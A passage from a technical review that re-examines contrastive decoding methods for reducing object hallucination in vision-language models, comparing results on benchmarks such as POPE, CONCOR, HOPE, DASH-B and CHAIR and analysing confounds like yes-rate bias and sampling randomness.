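The same caution applies to methods that push the model towards "No". *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* reports that, with LLaVA-1.5, its method has the highest accuracy and the yes rate closest to 50% on A-OKVQA and GQA. If the greedy baseline answers "Yes" too often on those splits, as its low accuracy suggests, a uniform shift towards "No" could produce both results.

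### The plausibility constraint on its own

When the baseline uses sampling, the plausibility constraint can also raise the score. Yin and colleagues tested this by sampling from the normal run with the constraint but without contrast. For the 7B model, the constraint alone adds 1.2 to 1.9 points of accuracy in every cell. The next table gives the constraint's average gain on each split and the further gain from VCD.

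| Model | Split | Constraint alone | VCD beyond the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | COCO | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| | A-OKVQA | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| | GQA | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | COCO | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| | A-OKVQA | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| | GQA | +1.3 | +0.8 |

For the 7B model, the contrast helps on COCO overall, though it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points in the adversarial setting. It hurts on A-OKVQA. On GQA, its average gain comes almost entirely from the random setting, where it adds 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 in the popular and adversarial settings.

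The 13B results are more favourable to VCD, which improves on the constraint alone in all nine cells. The extra gain may not come from detecting hallucinations, because VCD's formula also makes sampling less random. Sampling from the normal logits multiplied by two, without a reference branch, would measure how much the reduced randomness contributes.

The constraint makes sampling approximate greedy decoding, as Yin and colleagues describe, but only partly on these questions. For the 7B model, the constraint recovers about half of the accuracy lost to sampling on COCO, 40% on A-OKVQA and less than a quarter on GQA. When the model is moderately uncertain, both answers pass the constraint, and sampling can still return the less likely one.

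ICD has the same accuracy, F1 and yes rate as the constraint alone in all six cells for the 7B model on COCO and A-OKVQA. Either the runs used the same random draws and ICD's reference branch changed no answers, or someone copied the figures from one method to the other. These six results therefore provide no evidence that ICD's contrast helps.

### One constant for every question

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, separated the average shift from its variation. In a yes/no question, contrast adds one number to the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". If that number contains useful information about the image, it must vary usefully from question to question. They replaced it with a constant $b$, so that the model answers "Yes" whenever

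$$\ell(\text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{No}) + b > 0$$

They used the 7B LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on all 9,000 COCO questions and tried values of $b$ from −6 to 6. They also tested each method's average shift as a constant.

| Method | Accuracy | Yes rate | Average shift | Accuracy with the average as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.49% | 41.2% | 0 | – |
| VCD | 85.04% | 48.2% | +1.23 | 86.48% |
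| ICD | 85.04% | 40.0% | −0.25 | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 44.3% | +0.63 | 86.43% |

The best constant, +0.84, reaches 86.86%, above greedy decoding and all three contrastive methods. It makes the model answer "Yes" whenever "Yes" has at least about 30% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The constant was chosen on the same questions used to score it, so 86.86% is the most that any constant could achieve on this set.

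Comparing each method with its own average shift is fairer because those averages were not chosen for their accuracy. Replacing VCD's shifts with their average raises accuracy by 1.4 points, and doing the same for SID raises it by 0.5. The variation in shifts between questions, which would have to contain any evidence of hallucination, therefore made both methods less accurate. For ICD, the variation raised accuracy by 0.11 points, or about ten of the 9,000 questions. Bendre and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis supports the same conclusion about VCD.

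This is stronger evidence against VCD than the near-tie rule's similar score, but it covers only COCO and one model. The best constant for A-OKVQA or GQA could be close to zero or negative, since the model already answers "Yes" about half the time there. The near-tie rule, which amounts to adding a constant, gives some support for this, because the amount that helps on COCO lowers accuracy on both other splits. It doesn't show whether VCD's variation between questions also lowers accuracy there, but repeating the test with VCD's average shift on both splits would.

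Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested a shift in the opposite direction by lowering the "Yes" logit by the same amount for every question. They used COCO's adversarial questions and a version of LLaVA-1.5 compressed to 4 bits. The hit rate fell from 78.3% to 72.5% and the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to about 6.1%. F1 fell by 1.1 points, but accuracy, calculated from the published precision and hit rate, stayed at about 83%.

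They also tried corrections that varied by question, based on signals such as how well the image matched the object's name according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The extra information about the image helped very little on these questions: none of these corrections improved F1, and their accuracies were between 83.0% and 83.4%, compared with 83.2% for the uniform correction.

One of the nine corrections was a variant of VCD that adds noise to the image's internal representation. It lowered both hits and false alarms, whereas VCD usually raises both. Whether contrastive decoding favours "Yes" or "No" can therefore depend on how the reference branch is built.

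### Why the same model can start with a different yes rate

If the effect of a shift depends on the starting yes rate, anything in the setup that changes this rate can also change how well a method appears to work. Jayakumar and Thilak show that the software that reads the answers can do this even when the model stays the same. LLaVA-1.5 begins its answer with a capitalized "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space, and its vocabulary has separate tokens for other spellings. A script that compares the logits of lowercase "yes" and "no" without the space compares two tokens that the model never produced in 9,000 questions.

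In COCO's adversarial setting, this script reads 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "Yes", which raises the yes rate from 45.2% to 76.0% and lowers F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%. None of the six surveyed papers on decoding methods states how it reads the answers. Differences in how answers are read might contribute to the conflicting baselines for A-OKVQA and GQA, but there is no direct evidence of this.

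The wording of the prompt also matters. In their tests of AvisC, Woo and colleagues did not ask for one-word answers, and LLaVA-1.5 with sampling had an average yes rate of about 55% on COCO, 66% on A-OKVQA and 68% on GQA. Yin and colleagues found rates of 41%, 50% and 51% with the same model and sampling.

VCD's average effect in the first and second setups is −0.2 and +2.8 points on COCO, −0.9 and +0.8 on A-OKVQA, and −0.3 and +1.8 on GQA. This fits the yes-rate explanation, and the comparison is useful because both setups use the same questions for each split. However, Woo and colleagues reimplemented VCD, and other parts of the setup may differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the yes rate.

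### Gains that a threshold shift cannot produce

A uniform shift towards "Yes" can add hits only at the risk of more false alarms, and a shift towards "No" has the opposite effect. A method that adds hits while reducing false alarms must therefore be doing something other than shifting answers uniformly. Chen and colleagues found that AvisC did both on COCO. They used sampling throughout and pooled POPE's three settings, with 4,500 questions about present objects and 4,500 about absent ones.

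| Decoding | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.36% | 8.11% | 41.23% | 83.12% |
| VCD | 76.64% | 10.36% | 43.50% | 83.14% |
| ICD | 72.91% | 7.02% | 39.97% | 82.94% |
| SID | 78.31% | 8.91% | 43.61% | 84.70% |
| AvisC | 76.02% | 7.04% | 41.53% | 84.49% |

With AvisC, the model recognizes about 75 more present objects and reports 48 fewer absent ones. Chen and colleagues call this "genuine hallucination suppression" and contrast it with VCD and SID, which make the model report more present objects but also more absent ones. SID is slightly more accurate than AvisC, so a ranking by accuracy would not show the difference in false alarms.

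AvisC shows the same pattern outside COCO. The table below gives its average effect on LLaVA-1.5 in Woo and colleagues' tests. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracies and hit rates.

| Split | Hit rate: sampling | Hit rate: AvisC | False-alarm rate: sampling | False-alarm rate: AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 86.6% | 88.0% | 24.0% | 21.4% |
| A-OKVQA | 92.0% | 93.8% | 40.9% | 38.9% |
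| GQA | 92.8% | 95.6% | 44.1% | 43.0% |

False alarms fall by 2.6 points on COCO but only 1.1 on GQA, and they rise by one point in GQA's adversarial setting. Still, a threshold shift alone cannot explain why both rates improve on all three splits.

Less random sampling can imitate the gains, because random draws cause both misses and false alarms. In a related result, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that changing the sampling temperature of text-only language models affects both their ability to discriminate and their preference for one answer.

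The constraint-only runs show how large this effect can be on the poll. In Yin and colleagues' COCO results, the constraint raises the 7B model's average hit rate from 73.4% to 75.2% and lowers its false-alarm rate from 9.3% to 7.6%. These changes are close to AvisC's in Chen and colleagues' tests, even though the constraint-only runs use no reference branch. On A-OKVQA, the constraint raises the hit rate by 1.8 points and lowers the false-alarm rate by 1.6, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 on GQA.

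On COCO, greedy decoding has a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than AvisC. Its hit rate is 76.2% and its false-alarm rate is 5.2% in Yin and colleagues' tests, compared with 76.7% and 5.7% in Bendre and colleagues'. Comparisons between papers can also reflect differences in setup.

Chen and colleagues ran the poll with and without the plausibility constraint, but they do not say which version their table of hits and false alarms shows. If the constraint was on, it could account for most of AvisC's improvement. If it was off, AvisC's contrast may have made sampling less random by spreading the logits apart. Running AvisC with greedy decoding on all three splits would remove both explanations.

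In Hu and colleagues' tests on GQA, SID produced more hits and fewer false alarms under greedy decoding. This is better evidence of improved discrimination, because neither a constant shift nor less random sampling can explain it. But the baseline in that setup answered "Yes" far too often, and SID lowered accuracy in Yin and colleagues' more balanced setup.

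## Multiple-choice and yes/no tests on Open Images and Objects365

Open Images and Objects365 include hundreds of object categories that COCO lacks. Chen and colleagues used both to compare four contrastive decoding methods on LLaVA-1.5. On their multiple-choice questions, VCD slightly lowered accuracy on COCO, Open Images and Objects365, while ICD, SID and AvisC raised it on all three.

### The two collections and their labels

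Open Images contains about nine million photographs, with boxes around objects from 600 categories. Objects365 has 365 categories, including all eighty of COCO's, and each image contains objects from about six categories on average. The photographs in both collections come mainly from Flickr, as COCO's do, so the collections add more new object names than new kinds of photograph.

It is harder to be sure that an object is absent from an Open Images photograph than from a COCO one, because Open Images annotators checked only some labels for each image, mostly ones that a classifier had proposed. An object whose label was not checked may still be in the photograph. Open Images also records the labels that annotators rejected, so a test can avoid this problem by choosing its absent objects only from those.

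Objects365 aims to label every category in every image, as COCO does, but its longer list of categories makes it easier for annotators to miss objects and confuse names. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *DASH*, a study of hallucinations on web images, that "glasses" in Objects365 means only eyewear and "soccer" means only the ball.

Even a few missing labels can distort a hallucination score, because a correct "Yes" about a visible but unlabelled object counts as a false alarm. Augustin and colleagues checked 137 apparent false alarms by the model PaliGemma on POPE's COCO images. The object was visible in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein found that wrong "No" labels are rare in POPE, but an accurate model answers "Yes" to those questions, so the labelling errors are concentrated among its apparent false alarms.

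### CONCOR's five-way choice

CONCOR is Chen and colleagues' test of contrastive decoding. The model sees an image and five object names, A to E, and must give the letter of the one that is visible. One option has a label in the image. The four false options come from the categories without a label:

- **Highly co-occurring:** the category that most often accompanies any one of the labelled objects.
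- **Scene-related:** the category with the highest average co-occurrence with all the labelled objects.
- **Scene-unrelated:** the category with the lowest average.
- **Random:** any remaining category.

One COCO photograph has labels for a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife. In a multiple-choice question about it, the correct option is "backpack", and the false ones are "person", "dining table", "zebra" and "sink". A person appears in 90% of COCO images that contain a backpack.

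Chen and colleagues ask each question five times and rotate the options so each object appears once under every letter. They then compare the options' logits in the normal run and the reference branch, before applying any plausibility constraint. All the logits come from the same position in the answer, so neither earlier text nor a preference for "Yes" can affect the comparison.

Their measure, the contrastive grounding margin, uses the gap $\Delta(w)$, which is the normal logit minus the reference logit. With one true option $T$ and four false options $F_1$ to $F_4$,

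$$\text{margin} = \Delta(T) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Delta(F_i)$$

A positive margin means the contrast raises the true object relative to the average false one. This example uses invented numbers and a contrast strength of $a = 1$.

| Option | Normal logit | Reference logit | Gap | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backpack (true) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| person | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
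| dining table | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| sink | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| zebra | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The false options have an average gap of 0.4, so the margin is 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6, even though "person" now has a higher logit than "backpack" and greedy decoding would change from the right answer to a wrong one. The margin averages over all false options, including "zebra", which the model was never likely to choose, while the answer usually depends on the false option with the highest logit.

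SID and AvisC rank differently depending on the measure. In a larger test on 2,000 COCO images, AvisC's average margin was 3.25 and SID's was 1.28. But on the questions that each method corrected, SID moved the true object 2.69 ahead of its strongest rival, compared with 1.28 for AvisC.

### Results on the three collections

Chen and colleagues ran the test on 200 images from each collection, using the 7B LLaVA-1.5. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

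| Images | Method | Margin | Share of positive margins | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | – | – | 65.6% | – |
| | VCD | −0.084 | 37.1% | 63.6% | −2.0 |
| | ICD | +0.382 | 91.1% | 69.9% | +4.3 |
| | SID | +1.102 | 71.4% | 73.0% | +7.4 |
| | AvisC | +3.354 | 98.1% | 79.2% | +13.6 |
| Open Images | None | – | – | 68.4% | – |
| | VCD | −0.055 | 42.6% | 67.3% | −1.1 |
| | ICD | +0.424 | 94.7% | 73.8% | +5.4 |
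| | SID | +1.431 | 76.6% | 78.1% | +9.7 |
| | AvisC | +3.439 | 98.8% | 83.5% | +15.1 |
| Objects365 | None | – | – | 54.6% | – |
| | VCD | −0.114 | 40.0% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| | ICD | +0.345 | 90.1% | 59.7% | +5.1 |
| | SID | +1.096 | 69.8% | 68.4% | +13.8 |
| | AvisC | +2.753 | 94.1% | 69.2% | +14.6 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three collections, whether measured by margin or by accuracy. The three that help on COCO also help on the other two collections, and SID's gain is almost twice as large on Objects365 as on COCO. The model does worst on Objects365, perhaps because its longer list of categories contains more objects that are easily confused.

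VCD lowers accuracy only slightly. If the accuracies count all 1,000 inputs per collection (200 images in five orders), as their decimals suggest, VCD gives 9 to 20 fewer correct answers. The larger COCO test gives firmer evidence of harm, because VCD corrected 62 wrong answers there but made 100 right ones wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. On the same test, SID corrected 288 answers and made 81 wrong, AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong, and ICD corrected 135 and made 8 wrong.

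### A test with labels removed

To see whether missing labels affect these results, Chen and colleagues deleted 10% or 20% of the object labels from a new set of 200 COCO images, either at random or with small objects more likely to be deleted. They then chose the false options again using the reduced labels, so some false options were visible in the images. At the 10% level, they generated 50 random deletions of each type and tested a mild, a typical and a severe one.

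The methods always ranked in the same order by margin. ICD's margin stayed between 0.37 and 0.38, SID's between 1.21 and 1.32, and AvisC's between 3.23 and 3.26. In the severe cases, accuracy without any method fell from 70% to about 65%, which is expected when some questions have two right answers.

VCD's margin stayed slightly positive, from +0.02 to +0.04, even with all labels in place. The negative margin in the three-collection test may therefore depend on which images Chen and colleagues sampled. The margin was close to zero in both tests, so VCD's reference branch did little to separate true objects from false ones. VCD raised accuracy in three of the nine conditions and lowered it in six.

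The deletions imitate the missing labels in Open Images, but in a milder form. They remove individual objects, so a category disappears from an image only when every labelled example of it is gone. In Open Images, annotators may never have checked for a category at all. Chen and colleagues treat every category without a positive label as absent and do not mention using the labels that annotators rejected.

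### What sampling can do to the margin

Chen and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, and this weakens the evidence for AvisC, SID and ICD. Suppose the reference branch gives all five options the same logit $c$. Such a branch has no information about the image, but with $a = 1$ the adjusted logits are

$$\tilde{\ell}(w) = 2\,\ell(w) - c$$

The contrast then has the same effect as halving the temperature, which leaves greedy answers unchanged but raises sampled accuracy if the model's preferred answer is usually right. The margin would also be positive, because it would equal the true object's lead in the normal run.

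It is unclear how much of the gains comes from this effect. Increasing $a$ from 1 to 3 on the COCO questions raised AvisC's accuracy from 83.1% to 87.2% and ICD's from 77.5% to 83.2%, which could reflect less random sampling, better correction, or both. SID's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.2% and VCD's from 69.2% to 63.3%, so their reference branches must do more than sharpen the existing preferences. A greedy baseline on the same questions would show how much of the gains comes from less random sampling.

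The test on three image collections also covers only one model. On COCO questions, ICD lowered the 7B InstructBLIP's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%, so ICD's gains on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to other models. With the 13B LLaVA-1.5, VCD had a positive margin of 0.18 but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The settings also differ from those in the original papers. AvisC ran with $a = 1$ rather than 2.5, and VCD used 500 noise steps, half as many as on POPE.

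### Why ICD and SID look better here than on polls

Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE and found that SID lowered its accuracy in most test settings with greedy decoding, but that SID and ICD raised it on average with sampling. Chen and colleagues also used sampling.

The test format also matters, because a general push towards "Yes" adds false alarms in a yes/no poll, but raising all the options equally in a five-way choice has no effect. On the questions that AvisC corrected, it raised the logits of all the options by 14 to 17, and nearly all of that increase cancelled out.

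A multiple-choice question also implies that one of the listed objects is in the image. A model may choose "backpack" over "sink" and still answer "Yes" when asked whether there is a sink. CONCOR therefore measures whether a method helps a model choose between objects, but not whether it stops the model from reporting absent ones.

Changing the question format can have opposite effects on different models. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares yes/no questions with a list from which the model could pick several objects, using the same Objects365 images. The list raised Qwen2.5-VL's hit rate from 70% to 80% and lowered its precision from 87% to 72%. For LLaVA-OneVision, it lowered the hit rate from 80% to 58% and raised precision from 81% to 88%.

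### HOPE: a poll on Objects365

Xie and colleagues built their benchmark, HOPE, mainly to find absent objects that are more misleading than POPE's. They took 2,000 images from Objects365's validation set and asked about six present and six absent objects in each. They chose the absent ones in three ways:

- **Co-occurrence:** categories that often appear with the objects in the image, much as in POPE's adversarial setting.
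- **Similarity:** categories whose names are closest to those of the present objects according to CLIP's text encoder.
- **Content-aware:** the absent categories that CLIP rates as the best match for the image itself.

The table shows false-alarm rates, calculated from the published precision and hit rates. The COCO column is from POPE's adversarial setting, which Xie and colleagues ran on the same models.

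| Model | COCO, adversarial | Objects365, co-occurrence | Objects365, similarity | Objects365, content-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 9.5% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 9.3% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 6.1% | 12.3% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.2% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 10.3% | 14.0% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 12.6% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 24.1% |

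All six models report absent objects as present more often on Objects365 than on COCO, even when the absent objects are chosen by a similar co-occurrence rule. They also miss more of the objects that are present, correctly reporting 81% to 93% of them on COCO and 70% to 81% on Objects365. The models are therefore worse at telling present objects from absent ones on Objects365.

The images, categories and labels all differ from COCO's, but vocabulary size does seem to contribute. When Xie and colleagues limited the candidates to a quarter, half or three quarters of the absent categories, precision was higher than with the full list. A longer list is more likely to contain an object that misleads the model in a particular image.

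Moving from co-occurrence to content-aware selection lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Some of that loss may come from label errors. If annotators missed a visible object, CLIP is likely to rate it as a good match for the image, so content-aware selection tends to pick the objects most likely to have been wrongly labeled as absent. Xie and colleagues describe manual checks only for another part of HOPE, which combines real objects with false descriptions.

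Their largest reported effect comes from combining the three lists, which lowers precision to between 55% and 68%, compared with 81% to 87% for co-occurrence alone. For each model, the combined test produces 85% to 90% as many false alarms as the three separate tests together. This is expected if it asks most of the questions from all three lists, up to 18 about absent objects for every six about present ones. Precision would then fall even if the questions were no harder, because there are more chances for a false alarm, as happened when Kaul and colleagues polled all eighty COCO categories.

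### DASH-B: images that mislead strong models

Augustin and colleagues searched for hallucinations in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, instead of sampling images from a labelled dataset. They started from 380 object names, including 100 each from Objects365 and Open Images. For each object, they retrieved images that might suggest it without containing it, and kept those where a detection program didn't find the object but the model answered "Yes" when asked if it was there. They then retrieved similar images to check that the error was systematic. For three models, this produced more than 950,000 images in 19,000 groups.

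Some of the associations are easy to understand. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in many mountain pictures that did not contain one. Others are stranger, such as "sausage" with baobab trees and "apple" with colourful wellington boots. The closest images in COCO's and Objects365's training sets did not trigger these two errors, so a test on either collection would probably have missed them.

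The results also complicate the COCO finding that models' descriptions often mention common objects that are absent from the image. Augustin and colleagues took Open Images categories at four levels of frequency and found more misleading images for rare categories than for common ones. The two findings are compatible because a model may rarely mention a ptarmigan unprompted but readily agree that it sees one when asked. The detection program may also overlook rare objects more often, although a manual check of 3,800 images for PaliGemma found that only 5.2% contained the object.

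For the benchmark DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues selected images that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B into reporting an absent object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images for 70 objects, and the team added about as many images with the object clearly visible.

| Model | POPE: false-alarm rate | DASH-B: false-alarm rate | DASH-B: hit rate | DASH-B: accuracy |
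|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7% | 59.1% | 96.8% | 68.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% | 98.0% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.8% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 14.4% | 42.7% | 97.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 23.0% | 95.7% | 86.3% |

The POPE column shows averages over the three settings on COCO images, and the figure for InternVL2.5-26B comes from Neuhaus and Hein's counts. The DASH-B rates do not estimate how often models hallucinate on ordinary web images, because every image had already misled two strong models. The order of the models is more informative, since PaliGemma2-3B has the fewest false alarms on POPE and the most on DASH-B. A low rate on COCO is therefore a poor predictor of how a model handles difficult images from elsewhere.

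### Mitigation methods on polls outside COCO

VCD and OPERA appear to have no published results on HOPE or DASH-B. Xie and colleagues tested no mitigation methods, and Augustin and colleagues tried only further training of PaliGemma, using images from their search that were not in DASH-B. The model's false-alarm rate on DASH-B fell from 73.6% to 54.1%, and they report that accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because their main results table lists the original model at 62.0%, with a higher hit rate. On POPE, which uses COCO images, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%, so someone who tested only on COCO would have judged the training harmful.

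Contrastive decoding has been tested on yes/no questions about video and 3D scenes. *MACD* (2026) adapts POPE to video and tests the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Its form of contrastive decoding reached 85% accuracy, compared with 72% for a simpler form. It had a lower false alarm rate (17% versus 40%) but also a lower hit rate (90% versus 96%). Both runs used contrastive decoding, so the comparison does not show whether either form beats ordinary decoding.

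*3D-VCD* (2026) applies a version of VCD to models that answer questions about 3D scenes. In the random setting of a yes/no test called 3D-POPE, it answered "Yes" to 75.2% of the questions, compared with 99.8% for an earlier system, and its accuracy was 68.0%. Its hit rate and yes rate imply that it still answered "Yes" to about 57% of the questions about absent objects. Comparing it with other 3D systems cannot isolate the effect of contrast, because that would require testing the same model with and without it.

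Medical images are harder. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) asked eleven models indirect questions about diseases in chest X-rays, such as where the signs of pneumonia were. Most models, including one trained for medicine, did little better than guessing. Seth and colleagues tested two remedies, LURE (which corrects a finished answer) and training with human feedback. They also discussed VCD and OPERA but did not test them.

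Other tests use new images but don't evaluate a decoding method. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests a hallucination detector on VOC2012, an older photograph collection whose 20 categories are all in COCO. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) compiled about 40,000 yes/no questions on objects that are out of place or have an unusual form. Ten models did worse on these than on typical objects, even when the category was common.

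## Free descriptions of images outside COCO

Answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions are too short for OPERA to have much effect, so long descriptions are a fairer test of it. They are also closer to ordinary use, where a person asks what is in a picture without naming an object first.

CHAIR, the usual measure of hallucination in descriptions, ignores objects outside COCO's eighty categories. Suppose a description of a bedroom correctly mentions a bed and a chair but invents a clock and a lamp. COCO has a category for clocks but none for lamps, so CHAIR counts one hallucination among three objects and misses the lamp. If a decoding method replaced the invented clock with an invented rug, the CHAIR score would fall to zero even though the description would still have two errors. Images from other collections may also lack the COCO labels that CHAIR requires.

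### The reference point: descriptions of COCO images

Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images in detail, with up to 1,024 tokens per description. They ran VCD and SID with sampling and the usual plausibility threshold of 0.1. The table shows CHAIR_s, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
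|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

All three models hallucinate least with greedy decoding. The constraint without contrast does better than VCD on all three and better than SID on the two newer ones. On LLaVA-1.5, SID does 1.6 points better than the constraint, but with 500 images that difference could be due to chance.

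In a further control on LLaVA-1.5, Bendre and colleagues kept the plausibility constraint but replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real adjustments. CHAIR_s was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself, and 51.5% with noise matched to SID, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

Random noise contains no information about the image, so this control amounts to sampling with the constraint and a little extra randomness. There is no reason to think the noise itself reduces hallucination. The result suggests that VCD's adjustment makes LLaVA-1.5's descriptions worse and that SID's adjustment contributes little or nothing.

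Bendre and colleagues also recorded whether the adjustment raised or lowered the logit of each object word the models wrote. VCD, SID and ICD each raised the logits of more than half of the hallucinated words, which Bendre and colleagues take as evidence that the methods do not suppress hallucinations. But raising a word's logit makes the model more likely to write it, so most of the words in the text can be expected to have raised logits.

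VCD raised a larger share of the hallucinated words than of the real ones on all three models (on LLaVA-1.5, 66.5% of hallucinated words and 61.1% of real ones). SID raised a larger share of the real words on all three (on LLaVA-1.5, 60.8% of real words and 51.1% of hallucinated ones). SID's adjustment therefore favours real objects somewhat, but too weakly to beat greedy decoding.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful COCO results for OPERA, because it includes plain beam search and reports recall, the share of labelled objects that a description mentions. The table averages its results over the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, on 200 images, with descriptions of up to 512 tokens. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

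| Decoding | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.0% | 13.8% | 75.0% |
| Beam search | 48.8% | 13.2% | 75.7% |
| OPERA | 43.4% | 12.7% | 73.5% |
| VCD | 56.6% | 15.8% | 75.0% |
| ICD | 54.9% | 15.9% | 73.9% |

OPERA lowers CHAIR_s by 5.4 points on average compared with beam search, but most of this drop comes from the 13B InstructBLIP, whose score falls by 14 points. The other three models' scores fall by 1.5 to 3.5 points. With OPERA, the models also mention fewer of the objects in the image. For the 13B LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s falls from 43.5% to 40.0%, but recall falls from 78.3% to 72.2% and CHAIR_i rises slightly. That model hallucinates in fewer descriptions because it names fewer objects, and the objects it names are no more likely to be in the image.

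Description length also affects contrastive decoding. When Min and colleagues fixed the 7B LLaVA-1.5's output at 64 tokens, VCD had a CHAIR_s of 24.0% and greedy decoding 27.0%. At 256 tokens, VCD had 82.5% and greedy decoding 67.5%. Like Anand and colleagues, they argue that the contrast weakens as the text grows. A weaker contrast would explain why VCD loses its advantage, but not why it ends up 15 points worse than greedy decoding. If VCD ran with its usual sampling, some of that gap would come from comparing sampling with greedy decoding.

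### nocaps and LLaVA-Bench

nocaps is a captioning benchmark with images from Open Images, designed to test captions of objects that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. On LLaVA-Bench, a language model grades answers to open questions about images. Yin and colleagues used both, along with CHAIR on COCO. In the table, lower CHAIR_s is better, and higher scores are better on the other two tests.

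| Decoding | CHAIR_s, COCO | nocaps | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.6% | 83.8 | 65.7 |
| Greedy with VCD | 25.4% | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| Greedy with SID | 24.9% | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| Sampling | 23.2% | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 22.4% | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Sampling with VCD | 25.8% | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| Sampling with SID | 25.2% | 81.2 | 64.5 |

With greedy decoding, VCD and SID worsen the scores on all three tests. With sampling, they again worsen the scores on COCO and slightly worsen them on nocaps, but their effects on LLaVA-Bench are too small to mean much. The constraint alone improves every score with sampling. Yin and colleagues mark SID's nocaps score with sampling as a gain of 0.2 points, but the score is 81.2, below the 81.4 for sampling without SID.

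These results fit the COCO findings, but they are weak evidence about hallucination. Yin and colleagues do not name the metric behind their nocaps scores. It is probably CIDEr, the usual one for nocaps, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. A caption can lose points on CIDEr for an invented object, but also for an unusual phrase or a correct extra detail. The drop from 83.8 to 81.2 therefore shows that VCD's captions resemble the human ones less, but they may not contain more false objects.

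They also do not say which model or which version of LLaVA-Bench they used for these tests, and one version uses COCO images. Their CHAIR_s scores are less than half those that Bendre and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5. Shorter descriptions or a different model could explain the gap.

Bendre and colleagues compared only sampling methods, not VCD or SID, on LLaVA-Bench In-the-Wild, the version with images from outside COCO. Greedy decoding again did best, as the table shows.

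| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 56.1 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 56.7 | 80.6 | 77.1 |
| Greedy | 62.1 | 83.6 | 79.3 |

Greedy decoding thus also beats sampling on free answers about other images, at least as scored by one language-model judge. The constraint recovers most of the difference for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.6 of 6.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 of 3.0 for InternVL3. The constraint alone would therefore not explain a method's gain of several points over sampling on LLaVA-1.5.

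### AMBER and the reversal of AvisC's success

The AMBER benchmark has its own object annotations, so it can count some hallucinations that CHAIR misses. Some of its images appear to come from COCO's test set, so it is only partly a test on images outside COCO. Chen and colleagues had the 7B LLaVA-1.5 describe AMBER's images, sampling up to 256 tokens.

| Decoding | Descriptions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of mentioned objects | Share of annotated objects mentioned |
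|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 46.4% | 10.6% | 50.7% |
| VCD | 46.4% | 10.5% | 51.5% |
| ICD | 40.2% | 8.9% | 51.5% |
| SID | 39.0% | 8.0% | 52.2% |
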